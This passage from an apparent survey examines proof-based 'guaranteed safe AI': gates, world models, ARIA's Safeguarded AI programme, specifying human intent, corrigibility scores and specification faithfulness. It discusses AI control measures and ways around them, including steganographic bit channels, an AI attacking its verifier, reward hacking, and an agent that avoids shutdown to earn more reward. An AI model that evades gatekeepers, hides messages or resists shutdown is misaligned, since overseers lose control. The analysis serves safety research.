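Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that safety requires proofs throughout the infrastructure an AGI could use. Chips would run only programs that carried a proof of compliance, and these programs would generally not be neural networks. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof of safety from the design software, the processors, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones, so that the plot could fail at any stage.

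The first premise is true, but "impossible" here means impossible according to the model. Omohundro has defended the third with Gödel's completeness theorem, from which he infers that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. The theorem does not imply this, because it concerns statements that are true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms, and a property can hold of one actual system without holding in every such structure. For example, Pérez-Acle's program never opens the safe, although no sound set of rules of about the program's size can certify that it never will. The practical version of the third premise, that complex systems are rarely safe by accident, is much more plausible and doesn't need the theorem.

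Tegmark and Omohundro also signed the 2024 proposal, which is more cautious. It allows for uncertain models, recommends continued testing, and accepts that there may be other ways to reach a quantitative guarantee. Most of the dispute since then has been about the second premise.

### A tank and a valve

Suppose that a compressor feeds gas into a tank whose pressure must never exceed 10 bar. Once a second, an AI decides whether the inlet valve should be open or shut. A gate lets the command "open" through only if the pressure gauge reads 9.7 bar or less, and otherwise shuts the valve. The world model consists of three rules:

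1. The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1 bar.
2. While the valve is open, the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second.
3. While the valve is shut, the pressure does not rise.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the pressure is at most 10 bar at the start of a given second. The gate opens the valve only if the gauge reads at most 9.7, in which case the true pressure is at most 9.8 and can reach at most 10 by the end of the second. If the valve is shut, the pressure does not rise. A tank that starts within the limit therefore stays within it, regardless of what the AI requests.

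Now suppose grit stops the valve from closing fully, so the pressure rises by 0.05 bar a second when the valve should be shut. From 9.8 bar, the pressure passes the limit after four seconds and reaches 12.8 bar after a minute, even though the gate correctly signals the valve to shut throughout that minute.

The argument that the real tank is safe had three premises: any tank that obeys the rules stays within the limit, the gate works as described, and this tank obeys the rules. The grit makes only the third premise false. A proof checker would still accept the proof, because the theorem is about tanks that obey the rules.

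An engineer who thinks of grit in advance can change rule 3 to allow a leak of 0.05 bar a second. The verifier will then fail to find a proof, because a leak that never stops will eventually overfill the tank. The engineer learns from this that the design needs another safeguard, such as a monitor that switches off the compressor if the gauge rises by more than 0.2 bar while the valve is shut. Gauge errors alone couldn't cause a rise that large. In the worst case the true pressure will have risen by 0.45 bar before the monitor reacts, so the gate must also shut the valve earlier, at 9.2 bar instead of 9.7. The new proof covers leaky valves, but it assumes that the compressor stops on command.

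Hatfield-Dodds has objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but here the wider guarantee depends partly on the monitor. The objection applies better to monitors that watch for failures entirely outside the model, since planning for those failures means accepting that the guarantee may not hold.

Extra safeguards can also make failure less likely without eliminating it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail once in n times, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in n² times. With n = 1,000, that is one in a million. If grit can jam both the inlet valve and a relief valve, their failures are not independent, and the real risk could be far higher.

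### Missing rules and missing measurements

The tank's rules are easy to write because engineers understand valves. In a detailed 2024 critique of both proposals, Andrew Dickson argues that nothing similar exists for the threats that most worry AI safety researchers.

Dickson's main objection is that biology and society have no complete set of rules from which to derive a proof. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made up of two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because the modeler cannot know who will repost a chatbot's answer or whom it will reach.

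Even with the right rules, a prediction needs a starting point. Dickson cites a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson also writes that engineers used formal methods to check software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

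Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. He says that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

### Bounds instead of exact predictions

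Nora Ammann, one of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal, replied to both critics that a model can be accurate without being exact. The tank model gives a limit on how fast the pressure can rise, without predicting the pressure itself. The proof needs only that limit and a starting pressure of no more than 10 bar, not the position of every gas molecule. A model that allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more, is called a *sound overapproximation*.

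Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. One could model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus into a cell, instead of simulating a whole body. Each model would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone. The specification is too strong, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

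This is a good answer to the claim that one must simulate the whole body, although scientists cannot yet do the test reliably. It does not cover every danger from synthetic DNA. One of Dickson's examples is a sequence inserted directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool, and such a sequence would not need a virus's proteins to get in.

In Omohundro's reply, a safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. The proof would therefore not depend on the biology. This is an access control problem, which formal methods handle well, though the board would have to approve every new sequence. The goal is also more modest than the one in the 2023 paper, where AI would not produce biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".

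Omohundro addresses the missing rules by pointing out that physicists already have laws that cover everyday phenomena, and each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules. These are enough for tanks and circuits, but knowing the laws does not make the calculation feasible for a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect models verified against fundamental physics to require an immense amount of computation.

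Critics object that relying on a world model only moves the problem. Proponents reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an inspector who reads "while the valve is shut, the pressure does not rise" can ask whether grit might keep the valve from sealing. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a long model may contain thousands of them.

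Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not necessarily follow, because the AI's knowledge may be spread through its weights in a form that no verifier can use. Also, an attacker needs only a model good enough for one plan to work, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan.

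The two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. Ammann recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, and does not present it as a complete answer to AI risk. Dickson expects formal methods to make drones and self-driving cars safer. They disagree about the cases in between, and about how much AI will help. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find counterexamples for human experts to review. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that modelling would remain the bottleneck. AI has since become extremely good at finding proofs, but its most famous results do little to settle the disagreement because they are in pure mathematics, where there is no outside world to model.

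### People in the model

Human behaviour is probably the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating it as *nondeterministic*. The model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to allow for all of it. This can work on a motorway. If the model lets the driver in front brake as hard as tyres allow, a car that keeps enough distance is safe whatever that driver is thinking.

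Nobody knows of a comparable limit on what people might do after reading a message. If the model allows every response, including harmful ones, the verifier will have to block every message. If the model leaves some responses out, somebody has to show that no reader would react in those ways. An AI that understood people better than the modeller did might find a message that provokes one of the excluded responses.

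Ammann would not let an AI with such abilities converse freely. The gate could require a proof that an answer is correct and another that it is the only correct answer. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, a choice that carries one bit of information. Listing the prime factors of a number in increasing order has a unique answer, but many different programs can correctly sort a list. An AI that can choose among 1,024 correct programs can hide a ten-bit message in its choice. Where requiring a unique answer is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits the AI can convey.

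This would greatly reduce the AI's opportunities to manipulate anyone, but it would also rule out most advice, writing and conversation. Nothing yet supports the premise that people can model human psychology well enough to approve open-ended communication.

### Proving properties of code

Another way to rely less on a model of the world is to prove things only about the AI's output, when that output is itself a formal object. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (von Hippel, 2026) calls this and related methods "scalable formal oversight", a term coined by Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono. In an example from von Hippel's *Proofs, Not Prayers*, a user asks an AI to write a calculator app and to prove that it has certain properties, such as the absence of specified vulnerabilities. A theorem prover then checks the proof.

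The method does not depend on how the AI works or on its goals, and it needs a much smaller world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the two programs to behave the same way and the new one to be free of certain vulnerabilities. The world model contains only the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

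This does more to protect the program than to prevent it from harming the world around it. One participant in the debate over Dickson's critique gave the example of software whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To rule that out, the proof would need a model of every server the software might contact.

Von Hippel acknowledges several other weaknesses. The specification may be too weak, and a capable AI might attack the verifier. The method also does not stop a model from explaining how to make a chemical weapon. Helping AI to write verified code could make a misaligned AI more capable. Von Hippel takes this risk seriously but accepts it because software engineering may soon be automated anyway.

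The most important gap is the lack of good tools for writing specifications, and von Hippel thinks the programme is unlikely to be workable without them. A reader objected that better tools would only move the difficulty elsewhere, since no proof can settle whether a specification captures the world, and von Hippel agreed. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about world models, although a specification for code usually has to capture much less of the world. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, accepts a division of labour in which the verifier checks the answer and the human checks the question, a task that people may be unable to delegate.

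Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI. Machine learning will still outperform explicit programs at many tasks, and a system that only gives answers is easy to turn into an agent. A user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action, written as commands to a robot, and run those commands.

### A factory without people

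Chlipala, whose work on verified systems produced the lightbulb and the garage door, proposes changing the surroundings so that they are easier to model. The proposal has three steps:

1. Find a part of the economy in which machines can make all the decisions.
2. Design that part and its AI agents together, so that the agents can understand their surroundings as cheaply as possible.
3. Write a precise interface that states what it provides to the rest of the world.

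The main example is an autonomous factory, a walled space that produces certain goods. The specification describes what the factory must produce and what must not happen, such as toxic fumes leaking through the walls. Inside, the machines do not need to understand natural language or work safely around people. They may not need ordinary vision either, because they can follow fixed paths with markers that are easy to detect. Even if the AI rewrites its own software in a language no person can read, proofs can show that each version still meets the specification.

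Chlipala compares this to the digital abstraction, which lets programmers ignore voltages. The comparison also explains why joining factories could simplify specifications. If a factory that makes engines is joined to one that builds cars from them, customers need only a specification for the cars. The engine specification becomes internal, like the instruction set in a system verified from application to circuit.

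The proposal puts the AI in a box to shield it from the world's complexity, whereas the older idea of boxing was meant to protect the world from the AI. Inside the box, the AI can rely on explicit reasoning instead of learned guesses. Keeping people out means the model doesn't have to include human behavior, the part that is hardest to justify, but this no longer holds if something breaks and a person has to go in to repair it.

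Physical faults can still occur inside the factory, such as grit collecting in a valve. Chlipala accepts that the relevant physics will be difficult to capture and that sabotage could create conditions the system's abstractions leave out. The interface also has to describe what people want from the goods. Even a medicine made exactly to specification can have an unknown side effect, and predicting it again requires a model of the human body.

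### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. David Dalrymple, the first-named researcher on the 2024 proposal, was its first director. The original plan had three parts:

- Tools: a shared language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* archive lists 22 projects on the theory alone.
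- Machine learning: £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use these tools.
- Applications: demonstrations in settings such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported in April 2025 that nine teams would work on this part.

The programme also had a political aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of its thesis, Ammann writes that ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

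In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He concluded that commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the tools and widened their scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

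ARIA then also dropped the next round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects could finish. The round was meant to show that people could use AI through a gatekeeper with far less risk than through a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, this assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had falsified the assumption. A gatekeeper gives much less protection if an attacker can get high-risk AI elsewhere.

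Ammann, who became director in 2026, published the second thesis in May. It cites the speed of AI progress as one reason for the changes and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and still plans to move on to physical systems as the tools improve. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those in climate science and economics, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof would then show only that a model does not contradict itself, not that it matches the world.

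The changes leave Dickson's argument about modelling largely untested. They do not show that he was right, because the stated reasons for them concern the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement. ARIA reports progress on one physical application, in which a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now testing ideas with companies. As of October 2026, ARIA's page listed no AI system running a physical process under a quantitative safety guarantee, which was the type of demonstration promised in the first thesis.

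ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice for the May 2026 call put the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, plus £2 million to £3 million for a "red team" that uses AI tools to attack the results. Innovate UK Business Connect dated a second call to September. Under that call, teams work in eight-week cycles and the red team tests each verified system.

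This type of test has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which attackers failed to break formally verified components on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. An attack on one of ARIA's verified systems could succeed without breaking the proof, by exploiting something the model left out, as happened with the grit in the tank.

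## Whether human intent can be written as a specification

The specification for the gas tank was easy to write, because engineers can agree on a limit of 10 bar. Few of the things people want from an AI assistant come with a number attached. Suppose that a user with 4,000 unread emails tells an assistant to "reduce my inbox". Anyone who wants to prove that the assistant does what the user intends must first decide what the specification should capture. There are at least three candidates:

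- The *instruction* is what the user's words require. The inbox must contain fewer messages afterwards than before, which any mail program can check.
- The user's *preferences* are what the user's choices reveal. A specification could require the assistant to keep every message that the user, judging by past clicks, has at least a 50 per cent chance of opening.
- What the user would want *on reflection* is what the user would choose after reading everything and thinking it over. The user has not done this, so there is no record to check against.

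| Email | Instruction | Preferences | On reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's daily sale notice, which the user always opens | May delete | Keep | Unsubscribe |
| A letter from the tax office, unopened for three weeks | May delete | Archive | Move to the top |
| A message from an old friend, never answered | May delete | Archive | Keep, with a reminder |

Deleting all 4,000 messages satisfies the instruction, and so does deleting one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, reports fairly wide agreement among technical researchers that AI should not follow instructions so literally. Gabriel therefore separates an instruction from the user's *expressed intention*, which is what the user meant by it. But an assistant has to know something about the user's preferences and values to work out what "reduce" meant. Intentions can also be mistaken,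 as when a user in a bad mood intends to delete everything.

Preferences appeal to engineers because they leave a record, but they are an unreliable guide to intent. *Position* (2024), a review of alignment goals, notes that people prefer some things that harm them and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Similarly, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that clicks may not benefit the people who make them or reflect their values. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. If so, preferences are evidence of what matters to someone, and therefore a proxy for intent.

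The best-known proposal for aiming an AI at people's reflective wishes is *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which the AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Chlipala objects that the AI could do harm while it is still learning, for instance by filling social-media feeds with material chosen to provoke emotions it can measure. A rule against such experiments would have to be in place before the AI had learned what people want.

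### Why intent is hard to formalise

Formal languages are expressive enough to specify intended behaviour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode any desired behaviour if the reward can depend on the whole history, not just the current state. For example, the penalty for deleting a message could depend on whether the user asked last week to keep it. This shows that a suitable reward function exists, but not that anyone can find it.

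According to the *complexity of value* thesis, associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, no short description covers everything people value. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, adds that a foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours. But a short specification can forbid many behaviours. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and the sorting specification rules out all but one of them in two clauses. Nobody has found a similarly short rule for human values, and the complexity of value thesis implies that none exists.

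Compact rules are harder to find because whether an action is right can depend on context. Chemotherapy poisons a patient but may save their life. A rule that protects all mail from the user's employer becomes wrong when the user changes jobs. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward to drafting a contract. Economists assume that complete contracts are usually impossible, so they study how to write good incomplete ones, for example by planning to renegotiate once the parties know more. *The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that people may be able to represent values formally, but argues that the weakness lies in making the specification permanent.

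An incomplete specification is not necessarily dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. For example, omitting "do not insult my manager" does not matter if an email assistant can only move messages between folders, but it matters a great deal once the assistant can send mail.

### A theorem about harm

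Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that a complete specification of harm is impossible. The theorem covers any specification for which the truth about harm is "external":

I(O; I) < H(O)

O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I is the information in the specification. H(O) is the *entropy* of O, the average number of bits, or answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions, that someone needs to learn the true label. If half of all situations are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. I(O; I) is the *mutual information*, the number of those bits that the specification supplies. The theorem therefore states that every specification leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful. Its proof has two steps:

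1. O is external to the specification, so O contains information that I lacks.
2. If I(O; I) were equal to H(O), then I would determine O completely, which contradicts step 1.

Step 1 assumes the conclusion, because a description can fully capture something external to it. If someone tosses a coin and writes down the result, the coin is external to the note, but the note still records the result completely. What people want from a sorting program is also external to its specification, and two clauses capture it. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about a territory, but a map can still correctly show which side of a river every town is on. Sorting situations into harmful and harmless is a similarly limited task.

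The formal quantities also don't match what people mean by a good specification. Young proposes measuring alignment by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), with higher values meaning better alignment. Suppose we compare a specification's labels with the true ones, and half of all situations are harmful. A specification that is right 90 per cent of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, has a ratio of about 0.53. One that gets every label wrong, treating harmful acts as safe and safe acts as harmful, has a ratio of 1, the score for perfect alignment, because reversing its labels gives the true ones.

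Young's hospital example is more persuasive than the theorem. An AI told to "minimise harm" must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Some people would minimise the total harm, others the worst harm to any one person. Young calls this ambiguity *semantic entropy*, and it equals 1 bit if people are evenly divided between the two readings. Both readings are easy to write formally, but people have not chosen between them, so there is no single O for a specification to match. Someone with the authority to choose must do so before anyone can call the specification faithful, and those who preferred the other reading will still disagree with it.

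### The cost of agreeing on many values

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree about what is valuable. The model has N agents, some of them human, and M objectives, each of which scores every state of the world from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They agree when, with probability above 1 − δ, their expected scores on every objective differ by at most ε. In the basic version, Nayebi assumes the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, reasoning that anything hard for them will be at least as hard for real people and machines.

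Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Suppose there is one person and one AI (N = 2), the tolerance is about a thousandth (log₂(1/ε) is about 10), and the constant of proportionality is 1. Ten values then require 400 bits. A billion values require 40 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes, and a person answering one yes-or-no question a second would need about 1,270 years to supply that many bits.

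Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should settle on a small set. The bound gives this conclusion only limited support. It grows in proportion to M, the number of values, so it is exponential only if M is. It is also a worst-case result, and real values are related to each other. Someone who learns that people hate burns can guess that they hate scalds. A language model also learns a lot about human values from its training text. Nayebi has replied, correctly, that the bits must still come from somewhere, but using text that people have already written takes much less effort than asking 1,270 years of questions. Nayebi's model also leaves out motivation. An AI could agree with its user about every score and still act on other goals.

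Nayebi also proves a bound on the number of samples needed by agents with limited computing power, which learn only by sampling. Two such agents can start with beliefs that differ by a tiny amount ν and still need on the order of 1/ν samples before they exchange their first message. If there are D possible states, ν can be as small as about e⁻ᴰ, so with D = 100 the agents could need about 10⁴³ samples.

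From this Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. The inference needs three premises:

1. A limited number of samples will miss some rare states.
2. In some of the missed states, the reward differs from what people intend.
3. The AI finds such a state and exploits it.

The theorem supports only premise 1, and only for agents that learn by sampling, not for verifiers that read a network's weights. Premise 2 is plausible for rewards learned from examples but false for the two-clause sorting specification. Premise 3 depends on what the AI can reach and how hard it searches. Trained models do hack rewards, but the evidence comes from experiments, not the theorem. Nayebi advises concentrating on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous, which is sensible even if reward hacking is not inevitable.

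Nayebi also describes two agents who could take a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits to agree on a single objective. This figure is an upper bound for one particular method, so agreement might take far fewer steps.

### Specifying corrigibility instead

Nayebi advises settling on a few values, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes *corrigibility*. Under a 2015 definition, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, ensures that any agents it creates do the same, and otherwise performs its task.

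Maximising a single reward tends to conflict with this. If the inbox assistant earns a point for each message it files and nothing after shutdown, it earns more by staying on. Nayebi instead gives the agent five scores, in order of priority:

| Score | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down |
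| U₂, switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if all the agent's statements are true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, caution | A penalty for changing which other goals remain achievable |
| U₅, task | Between −B and B, depending on how useful the result is |

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh a safety failure. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps. Much of this result is built in, because the most heavily weighted score directly rewards waiting for approval.

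A real system would have to learn the scores and would make mistakes. Nayebi's bound for this case has three assumptions:

1. In every possible situation, the learned total differs from the true total by at most ε_model.
2. The agent's policy falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl.
3. Three safety margins are positive. With c as the size of the smallest caution penalty, they are:
   - Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
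   - Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
   - Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

A failure means that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or incurs a caution penalty. Its probability satisfies

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

For example, let the weights be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, with B = 1 and c = 0.5. The margins are then 1, 5 and 0.5, and the first bracket is 3.2. If both errors are at most 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 1.6 per cent.

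Assumption 1 is very demanding because the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, whereas the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. Nayebi's own work on sampling shows why tests cannot establish such a limit when there are many possible states. Nayebi acknowledges that the risk of reward hacking then depends on the quality of the data and the evaluation.

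The extension to many rounds is much weaker. It uses a *discount factor* γ, the value now of a reward of 1 in the next round. Every margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Since the margin Δ₃ is less than α₄ and the sum is more than 4α₄, γ must be below 1/9, so the theorem covers only agents that give very little weight to future rewards. Its bound on failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and for ten rounds it is more than 400 million times the corresponding bound for one.

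Nayebi's defence is that the safety scores test only the current step, so looking ahead affects only the task. If an agent really treated each round separately, the risks would at most add up, so a risk of one in a million per round would come to no more than one in a thousand over 1,000 rounds. The hard part is training a system that plans ahead for its task but not for its safety scores.

Nayebi also claims that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether an agent has any chance of a violation within a limited number of steps. As stated, this would imply that a fast randomised method can solve every problem in NP, which nobody has shown to be possible. An agent could guess an answer to a hard puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess was right, so deciding whether it could misbehave would reveal whether the puzzle had a solution. Sampling can show that violations are rare but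 cannot rule them out.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. The proof that people benefit in the one-round game assumes a vigilant human who stops the agent whenever its action would be worse on average than shutting down. A user who approves 4,000 inbox proposals without reading them does not meet that condition. In the version published at a 2026 workshop, Nayebi relies on the caution score to block true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes, but the score does not block those whose effects are reversible. Nayebi also says in that version that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

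### Leaving people out of the specification

Corrigibility still requires a specification that refers to people, since somebody has to approve actions and press the switch. Chlipala suggests a top-level specification that does not mention humans.

The argument comes from experience with large proofs, where a complicated specification leads to a complicated program and proof, partly because its concerns interact. Ten concerns form 45 pairs that a proof may have to consider, and 100 concerns form 4,950. Chlipala compares humans to the worst kind of legacy software, because evolution never favoured values that a computer could easily read. But the final theorem might not have to include a model of human beings, just as it can leave out the definition of a programming language. The AI would build the model for its own use, and the proof would show only that the model helped to achieve some simpler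 goal.

The comparison is limited because joined proofs expose only the mistakes that affect whether the top-level specification holds. If that specification does not mention people, the proof may succeed even if the system mistreats them.

Chlipala therefore looks for a rule that picks out whose interests count without naming humans. The proposed rule defines an individual as the largest unit whose computation is well integrated, internally aligned and past a certain scale. A cell is too small, and half a brain is excluded because the whole brain also qualifies. A corporation is large enough, but its employees have goals of their own, so it is not well enough integrated. To set the scale, Chlipala would ask how capable individuals must be before a society of them can work on the alignment problem. Evolution is slow, so the first society able to do this should consist of the simplest individuals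 that can.

Chlipala concedes that the rule might overlook children, whose brains are still developing. A lower threshold would include them, but might also include many animals. Counting expected future development would also include children, but it could extend to a half-built data centre and would not cover an adult with advanced dementia.

Supercomputers cause the opposite problem. By a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, while the Frontier supercomputer performs about 10¹⁸ and can devote them all to one task for one owner. The rule may therefore count Frontier as an individual. Chlipala suggests that this might be acceptable given a forecast of where such machines are heading. An upper limit on scale would exclude Frontier, but it would be hard to justify without assuming that the rule should select humans, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

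Even if the rule found exactly the right individuals, it would not specify how an AI should treat them. Chlipala mentions that the AI could work out from first principles what minds of that scale want, or follow a principle of noninterference, measured by how much its actions disturb statistical patterns in those minds. But that measure would rate lifesaving surgery as a large disturbance and watching a stranger drown as none. To tell help from harm, the AI would need to know what people want, which Chlipala hoped to leave out.

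Chlipala also argues that the choice of goal may matter less than people fear. Even an AI built to maximise paperclips would need to spread many independent minds through space, because distant threats require quick local responses and no signal travels faster than light. Critics replied that those minds might be miserable. The argument also gives no reason to think that existing people would be safe, and Chlipala treats giving special weight to human life as a separate problem.

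### A few exact prohibitions

A compromise is to specify a few prohibitions exactly and leave the rest to the AI's judgement. For the inbox, the rules might be:

1. Never permanently delete a message.
2. Never send a message that the user has not approved.
3. Take no further action after the user presses "stop".

These rules concern events that software can record, so a gate around the model, like the one Moon and Varshney verified, could enforce them whatever the model does. Predicting harm would be much harder. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2021 result that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. Within the rules, the model decides what to archive and what to put at the top. The user can correct the model and add rules later, much as parties to an incomplete contract renegotiate.

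Even a short prohibition can be too weak. An assistant forbidden to permanently delete messages could still move them to the bin, which the mail service empties after 30 days. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action would violate the safety specification under each plausible interpretation. It blocks the action if any of these probabilities is too high. If one plausible reading of "delete" includes moving a message to the bin, the guardrail blocks the move. This makes the exact wording less important, but the guardrail blocks more useful actions as more readings count as plausible. Because the probabilities are estimates, Bengio and colleagues also accept less than a complete guarantee of safety.

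If the rule covers the bin and the gate works, a proof can guarantee that the assistant will not destroy any of the 4,000 messages, even if the model is careless or hostile, but not that the user will see the tax letter in time. The assistant could archive the letter without breaking any of the three rules. The user could restore it with one click, but that would not cancel the fine if the deadline had already passed.

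## Measuring whether a specification says what was meant

The gap in the three inbox rules was easy to find by hand, but one example doesn't show how often specifications go wrong. Ordinary software is a better place to measure this, because its requirements are often short and people mostly agree on the right answers. Even there, as Lahiri points out, the user is the final judge of whether a specification is right.

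A request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A formal specification can express either reading exactly, and a proof that a program meets the specification is equally valid if the specification expresses the reading the requester didn't mean.

Lahiri therefore looks for indirect evidence. If a specification rejects an output known to be right, it is too strong. To test whether it is too weak, one can *mutate* the right output, for instance by deleting an item, and check whether the specification still accepts it. Automated checks of this type exposed an error in a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had rated as strong. The specification required every item in the output to be in both lists,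 with no repeats, but it did not require the output to include every shared item, so the empty list satisfied it.

Sometimes only the user can say what was meant. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, using it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. TiCoder cannot catch a misreading of the request that all the candidates share, because their outputs then don't differ.

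### Two relations that should be equal

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, define faithfulness with two relations. R_intent contains every pair (x, y) in which x is a valid input and y is an acceptable output for it. R_spec contains every pair that the specification accepts. The specification is faithful if

R_spec = R_intent

Most program specifications have two parts. The *precondition* describes the valid inputs, and the *postcondition* describes the acceptable outputs for each input. Either part can accept too much or too little, so a specification can go wrong in four ways. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate them with a search problem. Given a sorted list and a number k, the program must return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list.

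| Flaw | Case that exposes it | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each item to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program can pass whatever it does on lists with repeats |
| The precondition checks only the list's length | It accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 | A correct program can fail |
| The postcondition allows only positions in the list | For k = 24 in the first list, it rejects the right answer, −1 | A correct program fails |
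| The postcondition does not ask for the first position | For k = 20 in the first list, it accepts 3 instead of 1 | A program can pass by returning any match |

The unsorted list shows how a correct program can fail. A binary search for 2 in the list 3, 2, 3 starts in the middle and finds the 2. It then moves left in case there is an earlier one, meets a 3, and returns −1, because in a sorted list nothing after a 3 can be smaller. The verifier rejects the program, although it works on every sorted list. Accepting too much is therefore dangerous in a postcondition but mostly an inconvenience in a precondition, where the danger lies in accepting too little. (Lahiri and Agarwal and colleagues both describe such errors as failures of "soundness" or "completeness", but they use the two words in opposite senses.)

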